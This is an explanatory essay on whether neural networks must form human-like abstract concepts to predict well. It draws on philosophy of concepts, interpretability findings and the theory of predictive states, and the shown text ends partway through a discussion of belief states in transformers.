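# Must neural networks learn human-like abstract concepts to predict well?

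## The claim and its premises

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples to make predictions, such as which object a photograph shows, which word comes next in a sentence, or where a planet will be tomorrow. Many machine learning researchers assume that a network can predict well on hard tasks only if it has formed the abstract concepts that people use for the same tasks, such as "wheel" or "noun". The philosopher Timo Freiesleben examined this assumption in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) and found the evidence for it mixed. *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* (2021), a short page from the research group AI Impacts, had called it an open question how far networks learn concepts that people could understand.

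### How a network learns to predict

A network consists of many simple units in layers. The bottom layer holds numbers that describe the case at hand, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the top layer holds the prediction. Each unit above the bottom layer takes the outputs of units in the layer below, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, described in a review of the field by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), is f(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, the whole network would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, and extra layers would add nothing. The network stores what it learns in the weights. In 2015, a typical large system had hundreds of millions of them.

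The weights usually start out random, so the first predictions are useless, and training gradually improves them. Suppose a single unit has inputs 2 and 0.5 and weights 0.5 and −1. Its sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.125 by one common measure, half the squared difference. Calculus gives the rate at which the error would change if each weight grew slightly, which is −1 for the first weight and −0.25 for the second. Both rates are negative, so increasing either weight slightly reduces the error. If the program increases each weight by a tenth of the size of its rate, the weights become 0.6 and −0.975, the output rises to about 0.71 and the error drops to about 0.04.

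Researchers call this procedure gradient descent. In a real network, the program repeats it over many small batches of examples and uses a method called backpropagation to carry the calculation from the top layer to the bottom. Researchers then measure the error on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. The procedure adjusts the weights only to reduce the training error and makes no reference to concepts, so if concepts appear in a network, they appear because they help to reduce that error.

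Many kinds of task take this form. To label an image, a network gives every category a score. In an example from LeCun and his co-authors, a network given a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, scored "Samoyed" at 16, "papillon" at 5.7 and "white wolf" at 0.4. For text, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the word that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Networks can learn in the same way to predict the next position of a planet or the next move in a board game.

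### The narrative and its proponents

Freiesleben sets out in four steps a story he finds in the machine-learning literature. First, networks now do things that only people could once do, such as classifying videos or producing human-like text. Second, people do these things using concepts: they see an image as a set of objects and take a text to follow grammatical rules. Third, to do the same things, networks must have developed the same concepts. Fourth, these concepts are located in the network's weights, units or layers, though accounts differ on which. Freiesleben and König (2023) word the "must" most strongly in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, where they attack the view that a complex task has only one solution, which is to use exactly the concepts that people use.

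Both descriptions come from critics, and the proponents' own statements are more varied. LeCun and colleagues describe image networks whose first layer typically responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, the third to parts of familiar objects and the later ones to whole objects, though no engineer designed these stages. They also give a reason to expect something like them. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and surroundings may differ in nearly every pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may have almost the same pixels. A simple weighted sum of pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together while excluding the wolf. The network needs an intermediate description that responds to the differences between dog and wolf but not to pose or lighting.

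In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) asked how networks can learn the complicated internal representations that recognising objects or understanding language requires. They treated such representations as necessary but left open whether they have to match anything in human thought. Their 2015 review even took the success of neural translation as grounds for doubting that understanding a sentence requires internal symbols and rules of inference, which is one traditional picture of how people think.

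Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, come closer to the narrative. After long study of single units in the image network InceptionV1, they put forward three claims, all labelled speculative. One, universality, is that analogous features form across different networks and tasks. They had found units that respond to curves in four networks of different design. They called this evidence anecdotal but suspected that the claim was true. Freiesleben reads them as holding that certain tasks force a universal set of concepts on any network, but they argue only that the same features recur across networks. One of their examples fits poorly with the idea that the features must be human ones. All four networks contained units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, apparently as a cue to the edges of objects. The researchers had not expected such units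 and at first found them confusing.

The best-known argument about text comes from Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, he imagined a network that has read a detective novel up to the point on the last page where the detective names the culprit, so that the next word is a name. He argued that a network that guesses the name well must have gone deep into the meaning of the book. Five months later he told another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote the text.

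The detective story is a good argument that a network must combine clues from all over a book to name the culprit in novels it has never seen. It does not show that the network combines them as a reader would, with notions of motive and alibi. Sutskever conceded in the 2022 interview that "understanding" is a nebulous term, whereas anyone can measure how well a network guesses words. He has since stressed that the models generalise "dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

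### The argument in three premises

The narrative is easier to test in the form of an argument:

1. Networks perform well on tasks that people perform by using concepts.
2. No system can perform such tasks well without abstract concepts.
3. The concepts that such tasks require are the ones people use.

Therefore successful networks have learned human-like abstract concepts.

A concept is, roughly, a representation that applies to some things and not to others and is used to recognise things, draw inferences and solve new problems. It is abstract if it covers many different cases by leaving out what varies among them, and human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Freiesleben's third step, that networks "must have developed the same concepts", treats premises 2 and 3 as one, although one can be true without the other. A task might require abstraction, yet a network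 could solve it using abstractions that no person has.

Premise 1 has the most support. LeCun and colleagues report that in 2012 deep networks almost halved the error rate of the best rival methods on about a million images in 1,000 classes. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, but it also learned to write verse, translate and do simple arithmetic. Networks have since gone far beyond both results. Freiesleben also accepts the premise, with two reservations. The standard theorems do not guarantee that training will find a predictor close to the best possible one, and the success he describes is in static settings, where new cases come from the same source as the training data.

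But premise 1 doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. It concerns what networks achieve and how people achieve it, and there can be more than one way to achieve the same result. For example, as Sutskever recalled in the Clearer Thinking interview, people used to say that a machine able to play chess would be able to do all sorts of other amazing things, but chess turned out to be a narrow task.

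Freiesleben gives a more everyday example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The network could rely on the shapes that define the two classes or on other cues that people use, such as shoelaces. It could also rely on cues that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters, or on accidents of the data, such as a background that happens to appear with one class. All four strategies might score well on a test set from the same source, and premise 1 would be true of each.

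The sweater example also shows how the other two premises can be challenged. A network that identifies sweaters by the background succeeds without the concept of a sweater, which counts against premise 2, at least for that task and data. A network that identifies them by texture uses a general feature that is reliable across many different sweaters, which is compatible with premise 2 but counts against premise 3.

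Freiesleben and König add two reasons to doubt premise 3. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other about the world, which networks don't have to do in training. People also face a great variety of tasks, while a classifier faces one. Both points are strong for image classifiers but weaker for language models. Language models are trained on human communication about a wide range of subjects, and human concepts helped to produce nearly every sentence of it, so learning those concepts is more likely to help a model predict the text.

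### How strong a claim

"Must" can mean several things, and the evidence that would settle the matter differs accordingly. From strongest to weakest:

- Human-like concepts are necessary in principle. No network could predict well without them, whatever its size and however much data it had. A single counterexample would refute this, even an absurdly wasteful one.
- They are necessary given limited data and computing. A table of every possible run of words, with the likely next word beside each, would predict text without anything that deserves the name of a concept. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ different runs of five words, and nobody could fill in such a table. A learner that sees only a tiny fraction of the cases may have no choice except to abstract. Against this version only a counterexample on a realistic budget counts.
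- They are usual in practice. Other routes to good prediction exist, but the networks that people actually train mostly arrive at human-like concepts. The universality claim of Olah and colleagues belongs here, as far as the recurring features are ones that people share. Testing it takes a comparison across many networks and tasks.
- They are some of what networks learn. A network picks up certain human concepts together with others that people lack. This is Freiesleben's own view of the likely truth.

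Evidence for a weaker version of the claim is not enough to establish a stronger one. Finding a wheel detector in a network that recognises cars supports the last claim and, with enough similar findings, perhaps the claim about usual practice. It gives little support to the claim of necessity, because it doesn't show how well a network without the detector could have done. Freiesleben complains that researchers in this area offer anecdotes instead of testable hypotheses. Part of the problem is that they seldom state which of these claims a finding is meant to support.

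The narrative's last step, about where the concepts are located, is also a separate claim. The boldest version assigns each concept to a single unit. Freiesleben considers the evidence for this very weak. He may well be right, but that would not refute the conclusion of the three-premise argument, because a network could have every concept that people have and spread each one over thousands of units. LeCun and colleagues describe something like this for words. A network trained on news stories gives "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" very similar patterns of activity across many units.

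### What depends on the answer

In practice, the claim matters most for whether people can understand a network. Freiesleben and König describe the hope that, if networks use human concepts and keep them in identifiable places, researchers need only work out which part stands for which concept to read the whole network as logical reasoning in familiar terms. Freiesleben thinks this hope is already causing harm. Some tools explain a network's decisions to its users by assuming that units represent human concepts, and the explanations are faulty if that assumption is.

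Whether networks learn human concepts bears on two older disputes in philosophy. The first is over empiricism, the view that concepts come from experience. A network that learned human concepts from examples alone would help show how that could work. The second is over natural kinds, categories that exist independently of human purposes. The chemical elements are the usual example. W. V. Quine believed that people have an inborn capacity to judge similarity, which lets them find such kinds. Freiesleben argues that if networks developed the same concepts as people, that would suggest that people also acquire concepts by solving hard prediction problems, without needing the inborn capacity. He does not rule out that human concepts are mere social conventions that match neither natural kinds nor the demands of any particular task.

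People can often predict the mistakes of someone who shares their concepts, such as taking a leopard for a cheetah. Networks also make mistakes that people would not expect. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an image classifier took a panda for a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. In another, a lending model could find an applicant eligible for a loan because they had bought a bird. He argues that such manipulations could not succeed against a network that had learned all the human concepts and no others. He also suggests that where safety is at stake, as in autonomous driving, it may be desirable to make networks rely on the same features as people, whatever they would have learned on their own.

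## What it is to have a concept, and a human one

A network that mistakes a slightly altered image of a panda for a gibbon might lack the concept of a panda, or it might have an imperfect version of it. Which is true depends partly on what a concept is, and theorists disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, or states of the mind that stand for things. Even theorists who accept this view disagree about what such a state must do to count as a concept.

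### Two roles and two conditions

Freiesleben looks at what concepts do and leaves aside what they consist of. He calls one role abstractional. A concept applies to some things and not to others, as "metro" applies to the systems of both Munich and London, and anyone who has learned it can tell fairly reliably where it applies. The other role is functional. A child has learned addition, for example, if she can solve several new, moderately difficult sums. Learning a concept is a matter of degree, so she may have the concept of addition and still go wrong whenever a number is negative. Freiesleben thinks both roles are essential, though he doubts that anyone can state exact conditions for being a concept.

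His definition counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. This is easy to satisfy, and which concepts satisfy it changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. Similarly, the image units that puzzled Olah and colleagues, which respond to fine detail beside smooth texture, probably came to stand for a human concept only when the researchers worked out what the units responded to. If describing a feature is enough to make it human, researchers can turn alien concepts into human ones just by studying networks. Premise 3, that hard tasks require the concepts people use, is more interesting if it is about concepts that people already had.

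Freiesleben also gives two conditions for saying that some part of a network represents a concept:

- Coactivation: the part becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or changing the part removes or changes what the concept contributes to the prediction.

For addition, this would be a part of the network, which may be a single unit or a combination of many, that is active whenever the network adds and whose removal leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before. Neither condition is enough alone. A part that is active whenever a wheel appears might play no role in recognising cars, and a part whose removal ruins car recognition might be needed to recognise anything at all.

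The word "representation" also has two meanings in this debate, which Duede explains in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023). AI researchers usually mean an internal pattern that affects behaviour or helps to achieve a goal, and Duede thinks it trivially true that networks contain representations in this functional sense. Philosophers of science usually mean that the parts of a model correspond to parts of whatever it models, as the variables in a simple regression equation correspond to measured quantities. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs correspond to things in the world, but sees no good reason to believe, in general, that its inner units and weights do. Freiesleben's conditions draw on both meanings, since coactivation is a kind of correspondence and functional role is a kind of effect.

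### Stricter conditions

Other philosophers require more than the ability to sort things and solve problems. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. A plausible explanation is that the first dog has separate representations of the two individuals and of the two roles, and can combine them in different ways. Camp sees this recombination as the common ground between philosophers, who have tended to tie concepts to language, and psychologists, who attribute them to many animals. A further condition is independence from the present stimulus, which an animal shows when it represents things that are not in front of it, as many do when they find a new route to a distant place. Quilty-Dunn rejects this condition. He holds that a concept is a representation of a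 certain sort and that having one requires no particular mental ability.

Gareth Evans had made a stronger demand in 1982, which he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the soup is salty must also be able to think that the soup is hot, and the same goes for every other combination of the concepts they have. The constraint is about which thoughts a person can have, so being wrong about whether the soup is hot does not violate it.

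Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007) proposed a more modest condition, based on the psychologist Irene Pepperberg's studies of a parrot named Alex. Pepperberg showed Alex pairs of objects and asked in what respect they were the same or different, such as colour or shape. He could also do this with objects he had never seen, including some in colours that were new to the test. Newen and Bartels concluded that having one concept requires a "minimal semantic net". To have the concept of green, a creature needs the concepts of at least one contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square. It must also be able to combine properties across the two kinds, so that green can combine with round but not with red. They attribute such a net to an animal if that is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour.

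In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), the philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a concept as both a component of reasoning and a way to access many kinds of stored information. He asks readers to imagine a crab on skis in a graduation gown. Most people can do this at once, and can then work out what the crab is doing with its claws and whether the gown is flapping. They use their concepts to retrieve what they have stored about crabs, snow and cloth, and combine it in thought into a scene they have never witnessed.

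When asked whether chatbots have concepts, Shea replies in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* that "concept" is a theoretical term that people can define in several ways. A rich definition would require working memory, control of attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A narrow one would require only the ability to combine representations freely, so some computer systems might qualify, along with young children and perhaps some animals. He also thinks it is unclear exactly what language models lack. If a model has learned from text which colours resemble which, it may have an internal colour space in which it could run something like a sensory simulation. Shea does claim that current chatbots do not think in the hybrid way that people do, and he considers this a deep difference whether or not it bears on having concepts.

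### Proxies for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) starts from a modest definition of concepts, because a demanding one would exclude networks from the outset. He takes concepts to be relatively stable, revisable representations that have at least a minimal meaning and explain why people and animals succeed at tasks such as recognition and inference. He still does not apply the term to networks.

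One of Boge's two reasons is about consciousness. A person can picture a triangle, vary the lengths of its sides and conclude that its angles always have the same sum. The conscious image partly explains how the person reaches that conclusion, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious. Some philosophers go further and hold that nothing can represent anything without consciousness, but many others accept unconscious representations. Boge relies more on his other reason.

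That reason is the plasticity of concepts. A student starting a course in epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", and then gradually connects it with many other ideas. Boge doubts that networks can enrich a representation in this way, because training has them minimise a single measure of error, whereas a person can practise arithmetic and then the guitar. He was writing about the networks of around 2022, and expected it to become easier to attribute concepts to networks once they handled several kinds of data.

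According to Boge, networks instead have functional concept proxies. An everyday proxy, such as a colleague who votes for you at a meeting, does your job only in certain settings. Similarly, something in a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the same causal role as a concept in all of those tasks but fails to do so in some task outside the set. A proxy for "dog" might help a network label every photograph in a test correctly but be useless for a new problem that depends on the fact that dogs have legs. The definition is permissive enough that even an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", Boge says, but the door's designers put it there, while networks develop their own.

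Boge argues that these are only proxies, citing the errors networks make. David Bau and colleagues (2018) studied a network that generates pictures. As they switched off more of the units they had matched with trees, the pictures contained fewer trees, so in that task the units functioned as a concept. Other units produced flaws, such as greyish-violet smudges in a bedroom. A person would be unlikely to learn that smudges go with beds. If the network treats the two as equally meaningful, Boge argues, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it, and the simpler explanation is that it has learned correlations between patterns of pixels.

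This argument is weaker than it may seem. Bau's team removed the units responsible for the smudges and the pictures got better, which suggests that the network did not need those units to draw beds. People also make smudged drawings of beds without losing the concept of a bed. Errors about the bed itself, such as regularly drawing beds on ceilings, would be better evidence for Boge's view.

Boge's second worry, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, is that in a vast and poorly understood data set, a network may find proxies that keep working on new data but that nobody has a concept for. The network then predicts well, but scientists do not understand why. The name contrasts with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that rely on proxies that fail outside the training and test data.

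Boge illustrates how this could happen with a particle physics experiment by Chang and colleagues (2018). They trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass, which the network had to infer from other measurements, no longer carried any information. In the simpler of their two simulations, the network then did no better than chance, so it must have been using information about the mass. The researchers could discover this because physicists already have the concept of mass, so they knew what to remove. They would not know what to remove if the network relied on a quantity that nobody had thought of. Boge considers such cases likely but not inevitable. A clear one would be a direct counterexample to premise 3.

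### More generous views

Cameron Buckner (2018) is more willing to speak of concepts. He argued that deep image networks succeed in so many domains because they perform what he calls transformational abstraction. Each stage transforms the output of the one before into a form that depends less on irrelevant variation, such as an object's position or pose, so pictures of the same kind of thing can start out very different and end up with similar representations. Empiricist philosophers had long struggled to explain how a mind that has seen only particular triangles could form an idea that fits all triangles, and Buckner thinks these networks show how this is possible. As Freiesleben notes, Buckner does not claim that the resulting categories are the human ones, so his account supports the need for abstraction in premise 2 more than it supports premise 3.

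Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a similar case for language models. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it:

- Conceptual understanding: the model connects many different descriptions or appearances of a thing to one internal representation.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects such representations with one another to capture particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
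- Principled understanding: the model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them.

Their main example of the first level comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared in response to various descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and to pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it probably didn't stand for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

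The pattern therefore meets Freiesleben's condition of coactivation. It also meets his second condition as worded, because changing it changed the output. But a setting ten times the maximum is far from normal operation, so the result shows that the pattern can drive the model's answers but is weaker evidence of how much the model depends on it in ordinary use.

The disagreement with Boge is about whether training can give an internal state a meaning. Many philosophers hold that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that networks meet this condition because training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. On this argument, a state selected for marking the bridge is wrong when it becomes active for something else. Boge had already argued that a network has no standard of correctness beyond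 training having ended near a minimum of the error. Both sides accept the same facts about training, so looking inside more networks may not settle this point. Beckmann and Queloz claim only a functional analogue of human concepts, and they think the same models also rely on memorised passages and shallow word statistics.

### Four test cases

Four cases make the definitions easier to compare. The first is the child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and the second is Alex with his colours. The third is a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Here, we suppose the table contains every sum anyone will ever ask. The fourth is a part of a neural network that detects sweaters by their knit texture.

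| What having a concept requires | Child: "addition" | Alex: "green" | Lookup table: "addition" | Texture detector: "sweater" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases and solving new problems | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes, judging by its answers | Yes, in part |
| One internal state that covers many cases and drives the answers | Probably | Probably | No | Only for "knitted" |
| Minimal semantic net | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody looks inside | No |
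| Recombination and thought about absent things | Yes | Recombination, at least | No | No |
| Every combination of one's concepts | Yes | Unknown | No | No |
| Reasoning that draws on imagery, memory and other stored information | Yes | Unknown | No | No |

It is unclear whether Alex had concepts under the stricter definitions, because Pepperberg's tests, as Boge describes them, were about objects that Alex could see. He had to give different answers about the same object depending on the question, so the object alone did not determine his response. But this is a weaker kind of independence from the stimulus than thinking about an object that isn't there.

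The lookup table is a problem for any definition in terms of behaviour, because it sorts correctly and never gets a sum wrong. It even meets Freiesleben's two conditions if the "part" is the whole collection of rows that contain sums, because one of those rows is in use whenever someone asks for a sum, and deleting them all removes the ability to add. But the table has nothing in common between the different sums. Each row handles one question, and deleting it leaves the others intact. To exclude the table, a definition has to require that the same part produces the answers in many cases, as Beckmann and Queloz do.

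The child poses a problem for Boge because her grasp of addition works in one set of tasks and fails in another, which fits his definition of a proxy. He could answer that her representation is revisable, as a concept should be, because she can learn negative numbers by building on what she already knows. That seems right, but it means that failing outside a familiar range does not by itself distinguish a proxy from a concept. Critics of networks would have to show that the failure persists despite further learning.

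Whether the texture detector matches a human concept depends on which concept we mean. It activates for sweaters and helps to recognise them, but it would also respond to a knitted scarf and miss a smooth fleece, so it is a typical proxy for "sweater". It may still detect knitting perfectly well, and "knitted" is a human concept too, though people seldom rely on it to tell sweaters from shoes.

The definition of a concept can settle the dispute before anyone examines a network. Millière (2026) likewise traces many disputes about language models to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Premise 2 is false if a concept requires everything in the bottom row, because simple image classifiers perform well without imagination or deliberate reasoning. If a concept requires only correct sorting and correct answers to new questions, premise 2 is true by definition, since any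 successful predictor has concepts, including the lookup table. Premise 2 is a substantial claim only on a definition between these extremes, such as one that requires a single internal state that covers many different cases and that the answers depend on, because a network could have or lack such a state.

### Three senses of "human-like"

"Human-like" is ambiguous too. In the weakest sense, a network's concept is human-like if it has the same extension as the human one, meaning that it applies to the same things. How close the match is depends on which cases are considered. In a catalogue where every sweater is knitted and nothing else is, "sweater" and "knitted" have the same extension, but adding one knitted scarf would make them differ. A high score on a test set shows that the network's final categories mostly match the human ones for the cases in the test, but not whether the same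 is true of any concepts it may use along the way, such as "wheel" in recognising cars.

A concept can also be human-like in its inferential role, which consists of the conclusions it supports and the evidence that supports it. People who know that something is a sweater infer that it is warm, goes over the head and may shrink in a hot wash. An image classifier could pick out the same garments without drawing any of these conclusions. Language models are better candidates for having the concept in this sense, since they can answer questions about warmth and washing as well as use the word. This sense matters most for Boge's argument about missing connections and for the parrot's semantic net.

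In the strongest sense, a network has a human-like concept if it computes the concept in the same way as a person. Two systems can give all the same answers but compute them differently. For example, a computer's processor normally adds whole numbers in binary, while a schoolchild works through columns of decimal digits. Beckmann and Queloz think language models differ from people in how they compute, because the models use many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel for the same task. That would not make their predictions any worse, since accuracy depends only on the answers.

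We can read a network as reasoning in familiar terms only if its concepts match ours in more than the things they apply to. Suppose a unit activates for exactly the things that people call wheels, but the rest of the network uses it only as a sign of dark, round shapes near the ground. Someone who labels the unit "wheel" will expect the network to treat a wheel on a workshop bench as a car part, but it may not.

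## What accurate prediction requires inside a network

Under the strongest form of premise 2, even a network with unlimited size, data and computing power can't predict well unless its answers depend on an internal state that covers many different cases. The imaginary lookup table predicts well without such a state, but the argument that one is necessary is stronger for sequences, such as texts and games, where a network has to keep predicting as new symbols arrive.

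### The best possible predictor

The optimal predictor is the rule from inputs to predictions with the lowest possible expected error, so it depends on how we measure error. Suppose 70% of customers with a certain faulty phone pay nothing for the repair, because it is under guarantee, and the other 30% pay £100. A shop wants to predict what the next such customer will pay. If it predicts c pounds, the expected squared error is 0.7c² + 0.3(100 − c)², which simplifies to (c − 30)² + 2,100. The best prediction is therefore £30, which is the conditional mean, or the average payment given what the shop knows about the customer. But £30 is a bad prediction under 0-1 error, which counts every wrong answer as 1 and every right answer as 0, because no customer pays £30. The best prediction under that measure is £0, the most probable payment.

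Language models usually train on a third measure, which depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The optimal prediction under this measure gives each possible next word its true probability. Freiesleben points out that in every case, the optimal predictor follows from the conditional probabilities of the answers given the input.

This fixes what a network should output but not how it should compute it. Take two tiny networks that give the size of a number x without its sign, using the function max(z, 0) that many networks apply in each unit:

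- Network A computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).
- Network B computes 2 max(x, 0) − max(x + 1, 0) + 1.

For x = −0.4, both networks give 0.4, and they agree on every number from −1 upwards. But network A has a unit that is active only for negative numbers, a candidate for representing "negative", and network B has no such unit. One of B's units is active for positive numbers and the other for all numbers above −1. If every input lies between −1 and 1, both networks predict optimally, and no test of their outputs on such inputs could reveal which one we have.

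For x = −3, however, network A gives 3 and network B gives 1. Freiesleben notes that the optimal predictor determines the right output only for inputs that can occur. Some manipulations that fool image classifiers use inputs outside that range, where even a perfect training score does not guarantee the right output.

### What universal approximation guarantees

In 1989 Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved a version of the universal approximation theorem. Roughly, networks with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to within any chosen margin of error across a bounded range of inputs.

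A simple construction shows why this is plausible. Three units of the kind used above can produce a triangular bump, an output that is zero everywhere except near one chosen point. We can place these bumps at regular intervals, multiply each by the right answer at its centre and add them up. The result joins the right answers with straight lines, and closer spacing makes the error as small as we like. A similar construction works for several inputs, but it needs more layers and an enormous number of bumps. Ten positions for each of 100 pixels would require 10¹⁰⁰ bumps.

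Such a network is a lookup table with smoothing between the rows. Each bump handles only its own small region of inputs, and no part of the network covers the many different pictures of a dog. Even if it is wasteful, the network is a counterexample to the strongest form of premise 2 for any task with bounded inputs and a continuous best predictor.

The theorem does little to explain why networks work so well, though people sometimes take it as an explanation. It guarantees that a suitable network exists, but training may still fail to find it. Freiesleben adds that depth is crucial in practice, even though one layer is enough in theory. Achille and Soatto (2022) stress in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* that the guarantee also holds only within the chosen range.

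### Predictive states

The bump network gets all the information it needs for each answer in a single input. A network that processes a sequence has a harder job, because an early input may matter only much later. Computational mechanics, a theory Crutchfield and Young set out in 1989, describes what an observer must retain from the past to predict the future as well as possible.

Its central notion is the predictive state. Two pasts belong to the same predictive state if they imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, call these states causal states and describe how to find them step by step. The procedure first groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. It then splits the groups according to the probabilities of the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. Once looking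 any further ahead would not split any group, the groups are the predictive states.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that someone who knows only the current predictive state can predict the future as well as someone who knows the entire past. They also prove that any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well must never group together pasts from different predictive states, except for pasts with zero probability. Finally, they prove that the predictive states take less memory than any other grouping that predicts equally well.

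The second result is that accurate prediction requires a memory that separates pasts with different futures. Suppose an observer's memory groups two pasts together, although a certain word has probability 0.9 of following one and 0.1 of following the other. The observer must make the same prediction for both, so at least one prediction is wrong. Later computation cannot fix this, because the information that distinguished the two pasts is gone. The result does not depend on a particular error measure. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, every prediction method sorts histories into groups, and groups that preserve all the information about the future are enough for an optimal strategy under any reasonable measure.

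A predictive state resembles an abstraction because it groups histories that differ only in ways that don't affect the future. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes these states as the coarsest grouping that still captures all the available information. But the necessity result only requires an optimal predictor to separate histories that lead to different predictions, not to group the rest, and the grouping is what would make the state abstract. An observer who keeps a word-for-word record meets the requirement without abstracting. Grouping becomes necessary only when memory is limited.

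The theorems also rest on strong assumptions. The sequence consists of separate symbols at separate times, its statistics never change, and the observer knows its exact probabilities but has no information about the future except the past. The observer must also predict futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that an observer who only has to predict a limited stretch can merge two states whose predictions differ only beyond it, which simplifies the memory without making the predictions worse.

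### A walk on five positions

For example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks on records of a walker moving along lines of up to five positions. The walker starts at the left end. At each step it moves left (L), stays put or moves right (R), choosing with equal probability among the options that keep it on the line. A network receives only the list of moves and has to predict the next one.

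| Position | Next move: L, stay, R | Chance that the next two moves are LL | Chance that the next two moves are RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

The odds of the next move separate the positions into only three classes: the left end, the three middle positions and the right end. Taken together, the chances of LL and RR separate all five positions. The walk therefore has five predictive states, one for each position, and distinguishing them all requires predicting two moves ahead.

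A network trained only on the next move might still need all five, because two histories can give the same odds for the next move but different odds for the one after. After R, the walker is at position 2, and after RR it is at position 3. The odds of the next move are the same for both. But if the walker then moves left, RL puts it back at the left end, where another L is illegal, while RRL puts it at position 2, where another L has a chance of one in three. A network that did not distinguish R from RR would therefore make a mistake one step later.

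Whether the network has to carry this difference forward depends on its design. A recurrent network processes one move at a time and passes only a fixed set of internal numbers to the next step. If those numbers were the same after R and after RR, the network would make the same predictions for every continuation, and some would be wrong. An optimal recurrent network must therefore give different positions different internal states, so that the position can be recovered from the state. It may still give R and RLR different states, although both lead to position 2.

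A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has access to all the earlier moves at every step, so it can recompute the position each time by counting the moves to the right, subtracting the moves to the left and adding one. The current prediction depends only on whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A large enough transformer could treat every complete history as a separate case.

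Abstraction saves a lot of memory even in this toy world. In the long run, recording the position takes about 2.3 bits on average, while recording 100 moves in full takes about 140. Limited memory therefore strongly favors a network that keeps only the position, but this argument supports the weaker version of premise 2, which is about limited resources.

### Beliefs inside transformers

The walker's position follows from its moves, but in many sequences an observer cannot be sure of the hidden state. For example, suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins in the middle and receives a 1 cannot tell whether it was the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random bit is 1 only half the time. The observer should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. Researchers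 call such a list of probabilities a belief state, though the term does not imply consciousness. The observer updates it by Bayes' rule after each new symbol.

This process also shows why the odds of the next symbol are not enough to predict later ones. After 01, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the symbol following it is certain to be 0 only after 01.

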